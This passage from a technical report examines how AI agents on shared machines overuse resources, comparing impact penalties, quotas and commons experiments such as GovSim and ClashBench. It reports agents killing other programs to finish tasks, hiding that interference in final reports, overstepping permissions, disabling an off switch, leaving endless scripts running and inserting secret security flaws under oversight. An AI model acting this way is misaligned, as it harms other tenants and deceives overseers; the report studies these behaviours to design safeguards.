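Both failures could also occur on a shared gateway. If the baseline is the nearly empty connection table of early morning, an agent has a reason to stop other tenants from starting work. If an agent's task is to repair a program that leaks connections, the repair helps the other tenants, but a measure that penalises any change from inaction would keep penalising it. The agent could escape the penalty by restarting the leak after it had received its reward.

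Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, doing nothing can no longer save the vase by the time it hits the ground, so the agent isn't penalised when it breaks. Researchers therefore simulate what would follow each action if the agent then did nothing, and compare that with the same simulation without the action. This still fails in an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues. An agent has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalised when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door.

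If a penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, an agent that starts an endless process, like the background scripts in "Agents of Chaos", would be penalised for starting it but would then have no reason to stop it, because doing nothing also leaves it running. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the start of the task, which gives the agent a reason to clean up. "Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" also points out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so almost anything else the driver does looks harmless by comparison.

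### From grid worlds to SafeLife

The early experiments used worlds of a few dozen squares. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested agents in five of them, where the possible faults were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, undoing a rescue and blocking a moving pallet. A planning agent with their penalty avoided all five. An agent with relative reachability, in its original form with an inaction baseline, avoided three, and an ordinary agent avoided two. A version of their agent that learned without a model of the world disabled the off switch because it looked only one step ahead.

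The test of future tasks counted unwanted changes per run. The sushi column counts interference with the dish, and the others count side effects.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
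| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked as its designers hoped on puzzles with fewer than three boxes, but with three the computer ran out of memory. The neural estimate could still handle three boxes, but it left about a third of the side effects. A server with hundreds of tenants has far more states than a three-box puzzle, so any measure used on such a server would have to be an estimate.

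SafeLife, a harder test, is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. An agent can wreck a fragile pattern just by walking past it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game and cautioned that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. They measured side effects as damage to green cells that the task reward ignored.

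| Task | Side effects, compared with the same agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The last row is the most relevant to a shared machine, which also changes for reasons other than the agent's actions. A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, did well in the three static tasks but usually left the agent with no reward in this one. The attainable utility penalty is the better candidate, but it can be too strong. The researchers raised its strength, λ, gradually to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The researchers tested the agents in the same worlds used for training, and damage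 tended to increase when training covered more worlds.

### Counting what others can still do

Most of these measures protect the agent's own options, a criticism that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes of both attainable utility preservation and future tasks. Protecting the agent's options often protects everyone else's too, since a broken vase, for example, is useless to all. But when a resource is shared, an agent can preserve its own options by taking more of the resource, which leaves less for other tenants.

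Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other agents into the formula. If everyone acts at the same time, the first agent's reward is

α₁ · (its own reward) + Σ αᵢ · (expected reward of agent i)

The designer chooses the "caring coefficients" α. The first agent may not know what the others want, so the expectation averages over the possibilities. For agents that come later, the researchers use the value of the state that the first agent leaves behind. Some variants count only the agent that ends up worst off, and others count harm to other agents but give no credit for helping them.

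In one of their experiments, two agents each have to build a box in a factory, and they share a single key. The second agent follows a fixed routine and returns the key when it has finished. The first agent learns what to do, with α₁ set to 1.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's behaviour | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
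| Between 1/90 and 1 | returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent ninety, so a tiny weight is enough. Many harms on shared machines may be equally lopsided. For example, an agent loses almost nothing by closing idle connections, and doing so may let a neighbour's installation finish. But the experiment gave the first agent an accurate account of the second one's interests. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address how an agent would get this knowledge in practice, or how to compare agents whose rewards use different scales.

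### Tests on language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. It replaces the Q-values, which are impractical to compute for such agents, with scores from a panel of overseers. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for a cautious default action. The system picks the action that maximises utility minus λ times the penalty, so it works while the agent runs and needs no retraining.

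It also sets λ automatically. After each step,

λ(new) = λ(old) + η · (loss − α)

where the loss is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η controls the speed of adjustment. They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which people have labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. These are the results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

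| Setting | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, and the loosest target did not reduce the player's performance. A second test used coding tasks, and weak overseers also restrained a stronger agent that had secret instructions to insert security flaws. The overseers' scores can measure anything, so an operator could in principle add a score for the service that neighbours receive.

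*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) applies the penalty during training. A program checks each action against fixed rules and subtracts a set amount from the reward for each violation. On a benchmark of shell commands, a small model trained this way broke the rules 0.66 times per task, compared with 3.71 times for one trained only on results. The two models solved only about 10% and 12% of tasks, a difference within the noise. The penalised model issued about three times as many productive commands, so it didn't break fewer rules just by doing less. Every model trained with the penalty but no reward for results stopped achieving anything.

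This is the best evidence that a penalty can change the habits of an agent that runs commands. The penalty isn't an impact measure, though, because someone has to write the rules in advance. A rule can forbid deleting a database outright, but opening a network connection is harmful only when the connection table is nearly full.

Developers also penalise waste during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a deduction for successful attempts that use many more tokens than other successful attempts at the same task. The deduction depends only on the agent's own token use, so it doesn't change with how busy the machine is.

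Researchers have made more progress on measuring side effects than on penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes, such as edits to the wrong calendar entry, in 15.2% of runs. Its scoring program compares an agent's actions with a list of what the user authorised. A list like this can't cover the load on a shared resource, because load depends on total use.

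### Five agents and one connection table

In the earlier worked example, each agent opens 500 connections a second, which take up 60,000 of the gateway's 262,144 entries. Adding a fifth agent therefore causes about one in eight new connections to fail.

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent only for changes in its own ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, so it can miss harm to others. An agent that already holds all the connections it needs can pursue those goals as well as before when the connection table fills, so it may receive no penalty. If its goals require new connections, the penalty reflects some of the harm, but only because the agent happens to need the same resource as everyone else. When six agents' tests use so much memory that the kernel kills a neighbour's database, the penalty misses the harm because the agents' own abilities are unaffected.

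Now suppose the penalty covers the neighbours' abilities, measured by the share of their new connections that succeed. With n agents, that share is 262,144/(60,000n), or 1 if 60,000n is at most 262,144. Each agent's penalty is λ times how much that share would rise if the agent were absent.

| Agents | Success rate | Success rate with one agent fewer | Penalty for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
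| 5 | 0.874 | 1.00 | 0.126λ |
| 6 | 0.728 | 0.874 | 0.146λ |
| 10 | 0.437 | 0.485 | 0.0485λ |
| 20 | 0.218 | 0.230 | 0.0115λ |

With five agents the penalty works well. It is zero until the table overflows, and then it gives every agent a reason to open fewer connections. If the other four carry on as before, the fifth can still open about 184 connections a second without harming anyone. The penalties add up to five times the actual loss, because each agent is penalised for all of it, but an excessive penalty is a smaller problem than no penalty.

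With twenty agents, the neighbours lose 78% of their connections, six times as much as with five, but each agent's penalty is one-eleventh as large. If one agent stops, the others immediately take up the space it leaves, so an agent that compares acting with not acting correctly finds that stopping would make almost no difference. Above six agents, each agent's penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of agents, so it shrinks as the harm grows.

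No single value of λ solves this. Suppose completing the task is worth 1 and crawling at full speed adds 0.05. λ must then exceed about 0.4 to make five agents slow down, and about 4.35 to make twenty slow down. At the higher value, each agent on a gateway shared by six agents would face a penalty of 0.63, and would give up work worth more than half a completed task to avoid it.

Adjusting λ automatically runs into the same difficulty. Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes that the cautious action causes no loss, but on the overloaded gateway, connections keep failing after one agent stops, because of the other nineteen. If the controller counts all those failures against that agent, λ keeps rising while the agent sits idle. If it counts only the failures the agent could have avoided, the loss is 0.0115 and λ barely changes. Adjusting a common λ for all twenty agents could work, since the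 table does empty when they all hold back.

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem in teams of agents. An incentive not to give any teammate too much power can disappear once one agent departs from the expected strategy. The paper's remedy is to recalculate the penalty in every situation, including those after something has gone wrong. That wouldn't help on the gateway, where the penalty is small because it accurately reflects the overloaded situation.

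### Charging the group

The penalty works better if the operator compares the gateway's success rate with what it would be if none of the agents had run, rather than if one agent had stopped. With twenty agents, the success rate falls from 1.00 to 0.218, and the operator can divide the loss of 0.782 among them according to use. Each agent's penalty is then 0.039λ, more than three times as large as before, and together the penalties account for all of the harm. This baseline seems especially suitable for a training run, in which thousands of sandboxes contain copies of one model and the developer is deciding how all of them should behave.

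Dividing the loss according to use matters because many developers train agents by giving a model the same task several times and comparing the attempts. Li and Shi explain that the model learns only from differences in reward within such a group. If every attempt receives the same deduction for a crowded gateway, the deduction cancels out and the model learns nothing from it. A deduction based on each attempt's own connections can differ between attempts, so the model can learn from it.

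*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) takes a related approach to systems of many agents, penalising each agent according to a responsibility score. It derives the smallest penalty that keeps collective harm below a chosen limit, and halving the limit doubles that penalty. Such a formula would allow λ to be set with much less guesswork, but only if the scores are accurate, which is doubtful when a kernel thread or crash reporter does the damage.

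### What the agent can't see

An agent can't calculate the penalty itself because the sandbox usually hides the connection table and the neighbours. Letting it do so would weaken its isolation.

The platform can calculate the penalty instead. During training, the operator can read the host's table, count each sandbox's entries and subtract the penalty after each attempt, so the agent needs no information about anyone else. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the game SafeLife could likewise report an impact penalty at every step of training. The platform can also estimate the baseline better than an agent could. It can rerun a recorded batch of jobs without some of the agents and measure how the others do. Live agents might behave differently the second time, though.

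This removes the need for the agent to see its neighbours during training, but not afterwards, because an agent can only learn to respond to what it observes. Suppose the gateway is crowded in one training session out of ten, always with five agents, and full speed is again worth 0.05. If λ is 0.5, the penalty in the crowded session is 0.063, so slowing down is worthwhile there. But an agent that can't recognise that session faces an average penalty of only 0.0063, so it never slows down. If λ is 5, the average penalty rises to 0.063 and the agent slows down in every session, including the nine in which this benefits nobody.

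The operator could tell agents how full the table is with a single figure, without revealing whose connections fill it. An agent trained with that figure could learn to hold back only when the table is nearly full. Agache and colleagues' concern about timing applies here too, since even a total may let one tenant infer what another is doing. A coarser signal, such as "busy" or "not busy", would reveal less.

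### Whose abilities count

The example scored neighbours by the share of their connections that succeed. The operator could reasonably score them instead by the chance that a package installation with 20 connections works at the first attempt. With five agents, this chance is 100% if one stops and about 7% if none does, so the penalty is 0.93λ, seven times as large as before. With twenty agents, the installation almost never works even if one stops, so the penalty is close to zero. The operator's definition of a neighbour's ability can therefore matter as much as λ.

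The operator also has to decide how to weigh one tenant against another. A thousand failed downloads in a training run may matter less than one failed payment. Equal weights would ignore this difference, and weights based on what customers pay would leave the cheapest accounts with little protection. One of the formulas in *Be Considerate* scores the worst-off tenant. This avoids both problems but lets a single broken job dominate every agent's penalty.

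The operator can use records left by tenants of the same platform, but it has no such records from the owner of a small website that many agents visit, so it can't measure how much slower the site has become for other visitors. A penalty could include an estimate, such as a fixed deduction for each request to an outside site. Like the deduction for excess tokens, this would be based on the agent's own use rather than on measured harm to others.

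## Do language-model agents hold back when a resource is shared?

Most agents run without any penalty for their load on shared resources, so whether they hold back depends on the model's default behaviour. In simulated fisheries, models from 2024 usually depleted the fish. Several newer models preserve the fish when there is plenty for everyone, but few do when there isn't. On real machines, agents often take a resource that another program already holds if their task needs it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from games or staged conflicts, and hardly any measures the load that agents place on neighbours in separate sandboxes.

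### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all the catches, and the agents can discuss them. Whatever is left in the lake doubles, up to the lake's capacity. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

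If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and double back to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If each catches 12, the lake recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the third month's catch empties it. An agent still has a short-term reason to take more. Once the group catches more than 50 tons in a month, each extra ton means two fewer tons the next month, but the agent that took it loses only 0.4 tons if all five share the loss equally.

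Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4-turbo. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never sustained it for the full 12 months, and typically exhausted it within the first two.

Many of these failures probably came from poor foresight as much as from greed, since models that were better at calculating the safe limit also lasted longer. The researchers then used the moral question "What if everybody does that?" to write a line for each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups lasted four months longer on average. But the agents could also read the safe limit in that line, so the improvement may have come from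 the number and not from the moral reasoning.

### Newer models

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight newer models in a version of the game where each agent needs seven tons a round to survive. The five agents together need 35 tons, and a full lake can supply 50. These are the results from five runs per model:

| Model | Fishery lasted 12 rounds | Nobody starved | Rounds with overfishing |
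|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 21% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's agents caught an average of exactly seven tons each, which was all they needed. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, but some caught so little that they starved, even though the lake could have fed everyone.

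Rehm also tested a lake that shrank during the game. The early surplus was just enough to cover the later shortage if the agents saved it, but they avoided starvation in only 5% of runs.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with four agents that drew electricity from a shared reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's withdrawals. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand. When demand exceeded the fastest possible refill by 10% or 20%, all three overdrew it. The researchers calculated that even a purely self-interested agent would have sustained the reserve if it gave enough weight to its own later supply, so the agents were harming themselves as well as the others.

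In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), GPT-5 and o3 preserved a shared pool of money in all five runs when every agent had equal access. This game made restraint easier than GovSim did, because the four agents also earned a share of whatever they left in the pool. An agent that took three dollars gained one point but lost 0.75. When one agent could choose last and take as much as it liked, the GPT-5 groups lost the pool in every run and the o3 groups lost it in three of five. An agent with no memory cap is in a somewhat similar position if all its neighbours have one.

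None of these games included the strongest models of late 2026, and differences based on five runs per model are rough.

### Does more reasoning help?

Longer reasoning can make a model less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a one-round game in which four players each decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The model cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% after 15 steps of reasoning. In a typical game of this kind, the pot doubles and is split equally, so a player gets back only half of each coin it contributes. Working this out gives a model a selfish reason to contribute nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models contributed less than traditional models in games where players could punish free riders.

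In a repeated game, an agent that reasons can also find a selfish reason to hold back, because it will need the resource later. Rehm tested this with a lake that eventually couldn't feed all five agents. The agents could propose rules and vote on them. Extended reasoning raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5% and cut overfishing from 58% to 35% of rounds. But all 11 successful groups had reduced demand by removing members.

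Reasoning therefore seems to help only when the agent will itself suffer from the shortage. The situation of a coding agent that finishes in ten minutes is closer to a one-round game than a repeated one, so better reasoning alone is a weak reason to expect it to hold back on a shared server.

### From a lake to a server

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends GovSim's result to agents that draw on shared credit for an online service. The comparison is reasonable, but a GovSim agent knows how many fish are left, sees what the others caught and can negotiate with them. A sandboxed agent usually can't do any of this. When Piatti and colleagues removed only the discussions, overuse rose by 22% among the four best models.

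Without communication, copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that asking such agents to predict one another helped when they had to choose different targets, but not when they all had to choose the same one, because their predictions differed if several targets looked equally good. They did better when each agent worked out a division of labour from the situation they could all see and took the part that matched its assigned role. In GovSim, this method raised the total catch from 207 to 400. On a server, where the agents can't see a common situation, a thousand copies might all retry a failed download at once.

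The incentives also differ. A fisher in GovSim benefits from catching more fish, whereas a coding agent gains nothing from memory its task doesn't need, which suggests that agents would overuse servers less than lakes. But overfishing also reduces the fisher's own future catch, while a full connection table usually clears within minutes of the agents stopping, so a coding agent has less self-interested reason to hold back.

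Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed the games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* with a case closer to a server in mind: many anonymous assistants sharing a rate-limited service. Three small models, instructed to act either selfishly or for the group, wrote strategies as computer programs. Each program received only the number of others that had held back in the previous round. The researchers then simulated users who copied whichever approach earned more. In a game with a renewable resource, on a scale from the worst possible total reward to the best, groups of four reached 91% but groups of 64 reached only 15%. Selfish strategies took over in large groups. This is a warning about large anonymous groups, though the result depends on users copying one another in this way.

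### Conflicts on a real machine

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on computers instead of in games. In each of 268 cases, a program was already using something the agent's task needed, such as disk space, a network port or a graphics processor. The researchers checked that the task worked when the resource was free and failed or slowed down when it wasn't. They then ran 17 models and recorded whether the agent finished its task and whether the other program still worked.

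In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the other program failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in the agent program Claude Code. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job and found another program using the graphics processor. It shut that program down and reported only that training was running.

| What the two tasks competed for | Agent deliberately interfered | Agent succeeded, other program failed |
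|---|---|---|
| A name or address, such as a network port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Shared data that either could overwrite | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| A lock or reservation | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| A finite pool, such as disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Divisible capacity, such as processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |

The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. Similarly, an agent in "Agents of Chaos" predicted the waste from its loops but left them running. In 31.9% of cases where an agent interfered and took the resource, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference.

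These rates don't measure how often agents harm neighbours in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues put a conflict in every case. The agents could also see the other program and had permission to stop it, which separate sandboxes would prevent. The last row of the table is closest to a crowded host, where tenants compete for capacity but can't control one another's processes. Its low rates are somewhat reassuring, but these agents could see the program they were slowing down, and an agent in a separate sandbox usually can't.

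### What other benchmarks score

Other tests of unrequested side effects mostly measure effects on the user's own files and accounts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a checker that marks an agent down for actions such as adding unrequested items to a shopping cart. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted unauthorised deletions, edits and reads of sensitive files.

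*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a score for excessive resource use. A language model reads the agent's logs and looks for endless loops, very large files and repeated failed commands. On code-writing tasks, it flagged GPT-5 in 1% of runs with one agent program, 5% with another and 35% with a third, so the software around a model can matter a great deal. But an agent's own logs can't show whether a neighbouring task slowed down, and a sensible test suite might do more harm than a small loop. Of these benchmarks, only ClashBench checks the health of someone else's task.

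### What a written instruction changes

Xie and colleagues told agents that they were in a shared container and should avoid affecting existing work. This lowered the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the other program's expense by about six percentage points, to 38.2%. Telling agents that they could stop local processes raised that share by about the same amount. Neither instruction made agents much more likely to notice the conflict, so the instructions mainly changed what agents did about it.

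Instructions had a larger effect in the experiments by Qu and colleagues. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they removed that statement from the same tasks. The effect may have been larger because these agents could always finish without breaking the rules, whereas a ClashBench agent might have to leave its task undone to comply. If so, asking an agent to close idle connections should work fairly well, but asking it to skip a memory-intensive test that its task requires should work less well.

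### Planning within a budget

An agent can plan its resource use only if it can roughly estimate what its task will require. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget, then replayed each session to the same model one step at a time. At each step, they asked the model how much more of the resource the task would use, or whether it could still be finished within a given budget. They tested five models on puzzles, web searches, software bugs and warehouse management.

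All five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, on every kind of task. In attempts that eventually failed, they usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and typically predicted failure only in the last 20%. Skill at a task didn't guarantee a good forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs (72%), but the budget it needed fell within its predicted range only 30% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant, which fixed 58%.

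Even poor forecasts can save resources. Stopping whenever a model judged its task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed attempts, while lowering the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models' optimism is a bad sign for systems like AgentCgroup that let agents declare their memory needs, although memory may be easier or harder to forecast than tokens.

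An agent that knows its budget won't necessarily use less. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) presents a tracker that shows an agent how many uses of each tool it has left, along with an instruction to "make the best use of the available resources". An agent could reasonably take this as encouragement to use its whole allowance. That is fine if the operator has reserved the allowance for that agent, but not if the operator has overcommitted the machine and hopes most agents will use less.

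It is unclear whether telling agents their budget changes their behaviour more than a hard stop does. Lin and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because their agents had no limit. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same tasks and limits, but tell only one group about the limits in advance. Advance notice would probably have helped in Anthropic's memory tests, because a model that knew the limit might have chosen a method that used less memory instead of installing large packages.

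## When does a quota work better than an impact penalty, and when worse?

A quota works regardless of what the agent has learned, because the kernel, a gateway or the platform enforces it from outside. An impact penalty protects neighbours only if training changes the agent's behaviour and the change lasts. Broadly, quotas suit resources that the operator can count and that fail suddenly, while penalties suit gradual harm from agents whose needs vary a lot. No experiment seems to have compared the two on agents that share a machine, so this advice draws on separate evidence about each remedy and on an economic result from 1974.

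### Six cases

| Case | Remedy | What the operator must know | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heavy user of a counted resource | Quota | The agent's use and the total capacity | Kernel or gateway | It blocks use that would have been harmless |
| | Penalty | The agent's use and the harm it does | Developer, in training | The agent can't tell when the machine is crowded |
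| Many light users | Quota | Total use and the number of agents | Gateway or platform | The limits add up to more than the capacity |
| | Penalty | The harm done by the whole group | Developer, in training | Each agent's own effect looks negligible |
| Uncounted kernel structure | Quota | A count that the kernel doesn't keep | Nobody | There is no limit |
| | Penalty | Which agent caused the neighbours' failures | Developer, in training | The wrong agent gets the penalty |
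| Legitimate short burst | Quota | The peak of each command | Kernel | It kills useful work or leaves memory unused |
| | Penalty | When a burst hurts someone | Developer, in training | The agent bursts at a bad moment |
| Outside service | Quota | All its agents' requests and the site's capacity | Operator's gateway, or the site | Other operators' agents overload the site anyway |
| | Penalty | The harm done by each request | Developer, in training | The charge is a guess |
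| Leftovers, such as endless scripts | Quota | When the task has ended | Platform | A process outlives the limit |
| | Penalty | What remains after the task | Developer, in training | Training ends before the harm appears |

In the earlier gateway example, five agents each try to use 60,000 of the 262,144 table entries. Capping each agent at 48,000 leaves about 22,000 entries for everyone else. But the cap also limits an agent to 400 connections a second instead of 500, even when the other four are idle and most of the table is empty. An impact penalty could let the agent run at full speed then, but only if the agent can observe how full the table is. Still, protecting every neighbour's connections seems worth slowing one agent by a fifth.

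A quota can also handle many light users if the operator divides the whole table among them. With 3,200 containers, each gets about 82 entries. If entries last 120 seconds, a token bucket could let each container open 20 connections at once and then about one every two seconds. That is enough for a typical package installation, but it makes a web crawler almost useless, even when the other 3,199 containers are idle. Many operators would therefore set looser limits, which add up to more than the table holds and so no longer guarantee that it won't fill. A penalty that compares the outcome with what would have happened without the agent doesn't help, because it shrinks as the number of agents grows. A fixed penalty for each connection doesn't shrink, and it still lets an agent use the gateway heavily when its task is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty.

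Neither a quota nor an impact penalty works well for a kernel structure that nobody counts. A penalty has a slight advantage because the operator can base it on the damage, such as neighbours' failed commands, without knowing which structure ran out. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a similar approach, in which DeepSeek treats an agent's crash of its own environment as a failed attempt and sends a "repercussion" signal to the training software. But if the crash takes down a shared kernel, the neighbours' environments fail too, and the platform has to work out which agent was responsible. The signal also arrives after the damage, so a separate kernel is better protection.

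Short bursts make it hard to set either a limit or a charge. Zheng and colleagues found that agents need their peak memory less than 2% of the time, so a hard limit that allows the peak is too high almost all the time. If the platform instead charges for memory multiplied by time, an agent that averages 264 MB over eight minutes uses about 127 GB-seconds, and a two-second burst to 4 GB accounts for only about 8. The charge would barely discourage the burst, which is right when there is spare memory but not when the burst is about to kill a neighbour's database. Delaying the command that causes the burst until enough memory is available seems better than a fixed limit or a fixed charge.

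When agents use an outside website, the operator has to guess how to set either a quota or an impact penalty, because the operator doesn't know the site's capacity or its other traffic. A quota is easier to correct, because the gateway can lower it within minutes if the site starts refusing requests, whereas changing a penalty requires retraining the model.

Quotas are clearly better for processes and sandboxes left running after a task, because a penalty would have to cover harm that continues after the training attempt has ended. DeepSeek's sample request for a container includes a limit on how long the sandbox may sit idle. Huang and colleagues also describe software that ends all of a terminal session's processes when the session closes. That should stop an endless background script whatever the agent learned in training, although a process that has detached from the session might survive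 until the sandbox stops.

### Prices and quantities

Regulators face a similar choice with pollution. They can limit what a factory emits, which is like a quota, or charge for each unit, which is like an impact penalty. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, works out which is better when the regulator doesn't know the factory's costs. With perfect information the two are equivalent, because for every limit there is a charge that leads to the same emissions. They differ only if the regulator has to choose before learning how much the factory needs to emit. Weitzman was writing about factories and planned economies, so applying his result to AI agents is an extrapolation.

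Suppose the operator plans for the agent to use the amount at which one more unit is worth as much to its task as it costs the neighbours. Four quantities then matter:

- **e** is the error in the operator's estimate of what an extra unit is worth to the task. It averages zero.
- **σ²** is the variance of that error.
- **v** is how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as the agent uses more.
- **d** is how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises.

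Under a quota, the agent uses the planned amount whatever the error. Under a penalty, it uses e/v more than planned, or less if e is negative. Compared with the quota, this adds e²/(2v) to the value of the task and d·e²/(2v²) to the harm, leaving out terms that cancel. On average, the penalty's advantage is therefore

σ²/(2v) − σ²d/(2v²) = σ²(v − d)/(2v²)

The quota works better than the penalty if d is larger than v, and worse if d is smaller. The table shows two examples with v = 2 and σ² = 1.

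| d | Value gained | Extra harm | Penalty's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | +0.19 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The flexibility that a penalty allows has the same benefit in both rows, but it does three times as much harm to the neighbours in the second. A high d means that harm rises suddenly. Weitzman's example is the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and the last free entry in a connection table is a similar threshold. His result therefore favours quotas for connection tables and disks, and penalties for lightly loaded queues and caches.

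The same server can move from one group to the other as it fills. In the earlier queueing model, a server completes ten requests a second and λ requests arrive. The users' total delay per second is λ/(10 − λ), so the harm curvature is

d = 20/(10 − λ)³

This is 0.16 at 50% load and 20 at 90% load. If v is 2 in the same units, a penalty works better below about 78% load and a quota above it.

### What the formula assumes

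The most important assumption is that the agent responds to the penalty as intended, using more of the resource until the benefit of an extra unit equals the penalty for it. Weitzman could assume this because his producers maximise profit and pay the price whenever they produce. An agent faces its penalty only during training, and its later behaviour depends on what it learned.

Weitzman also shows that uncertainty about how strongly producers respond makes prices work less well relative to quotas. If the strength of the response has an average of 1 and a variance of s², d in the formula becomes d(1 + s²). With v = 2 and d = 1.5, the penalty has a small advantage of 0.06 if s² is 0, but a disadvantage of 0.13 if s² is 1. These producers still respond sensibly to their own costs, so a penalty would work even less well on an agent that responds erratically.

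Several other assumptions matter:

- **Small errors.** The formula approximates value and harm with smooth curves near the planned amount. A connection table has a sharp corner, so the formula gives the direction of the result there but not its size.
- **Independent errors.** If agents need a resource most when their neighbours do too, quotas do better than the formula suggests. This is likely when a training run starts thousands of sandboxes together.
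- **Exact quantities.** Weitzman's quota fixes the amount a factory produces, but a limit on a server is only a ceiling. An agent that needs little can stay below it, which also makes quotas better than the formula suggests.
- **Slow adjustment.** The formula doesn't apply if the regulator can keep correcting the price or quantity and producers respond immediately. Operators can change a quota almost immediately, but a trained model may respond to a new charge only if it can see that charge.

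The number of agents matters as well. Weitzman considers n similar producers whose errors have a correlation of ρ. If total use, its value and its harm stay comparable, d in the formula becomes

d × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

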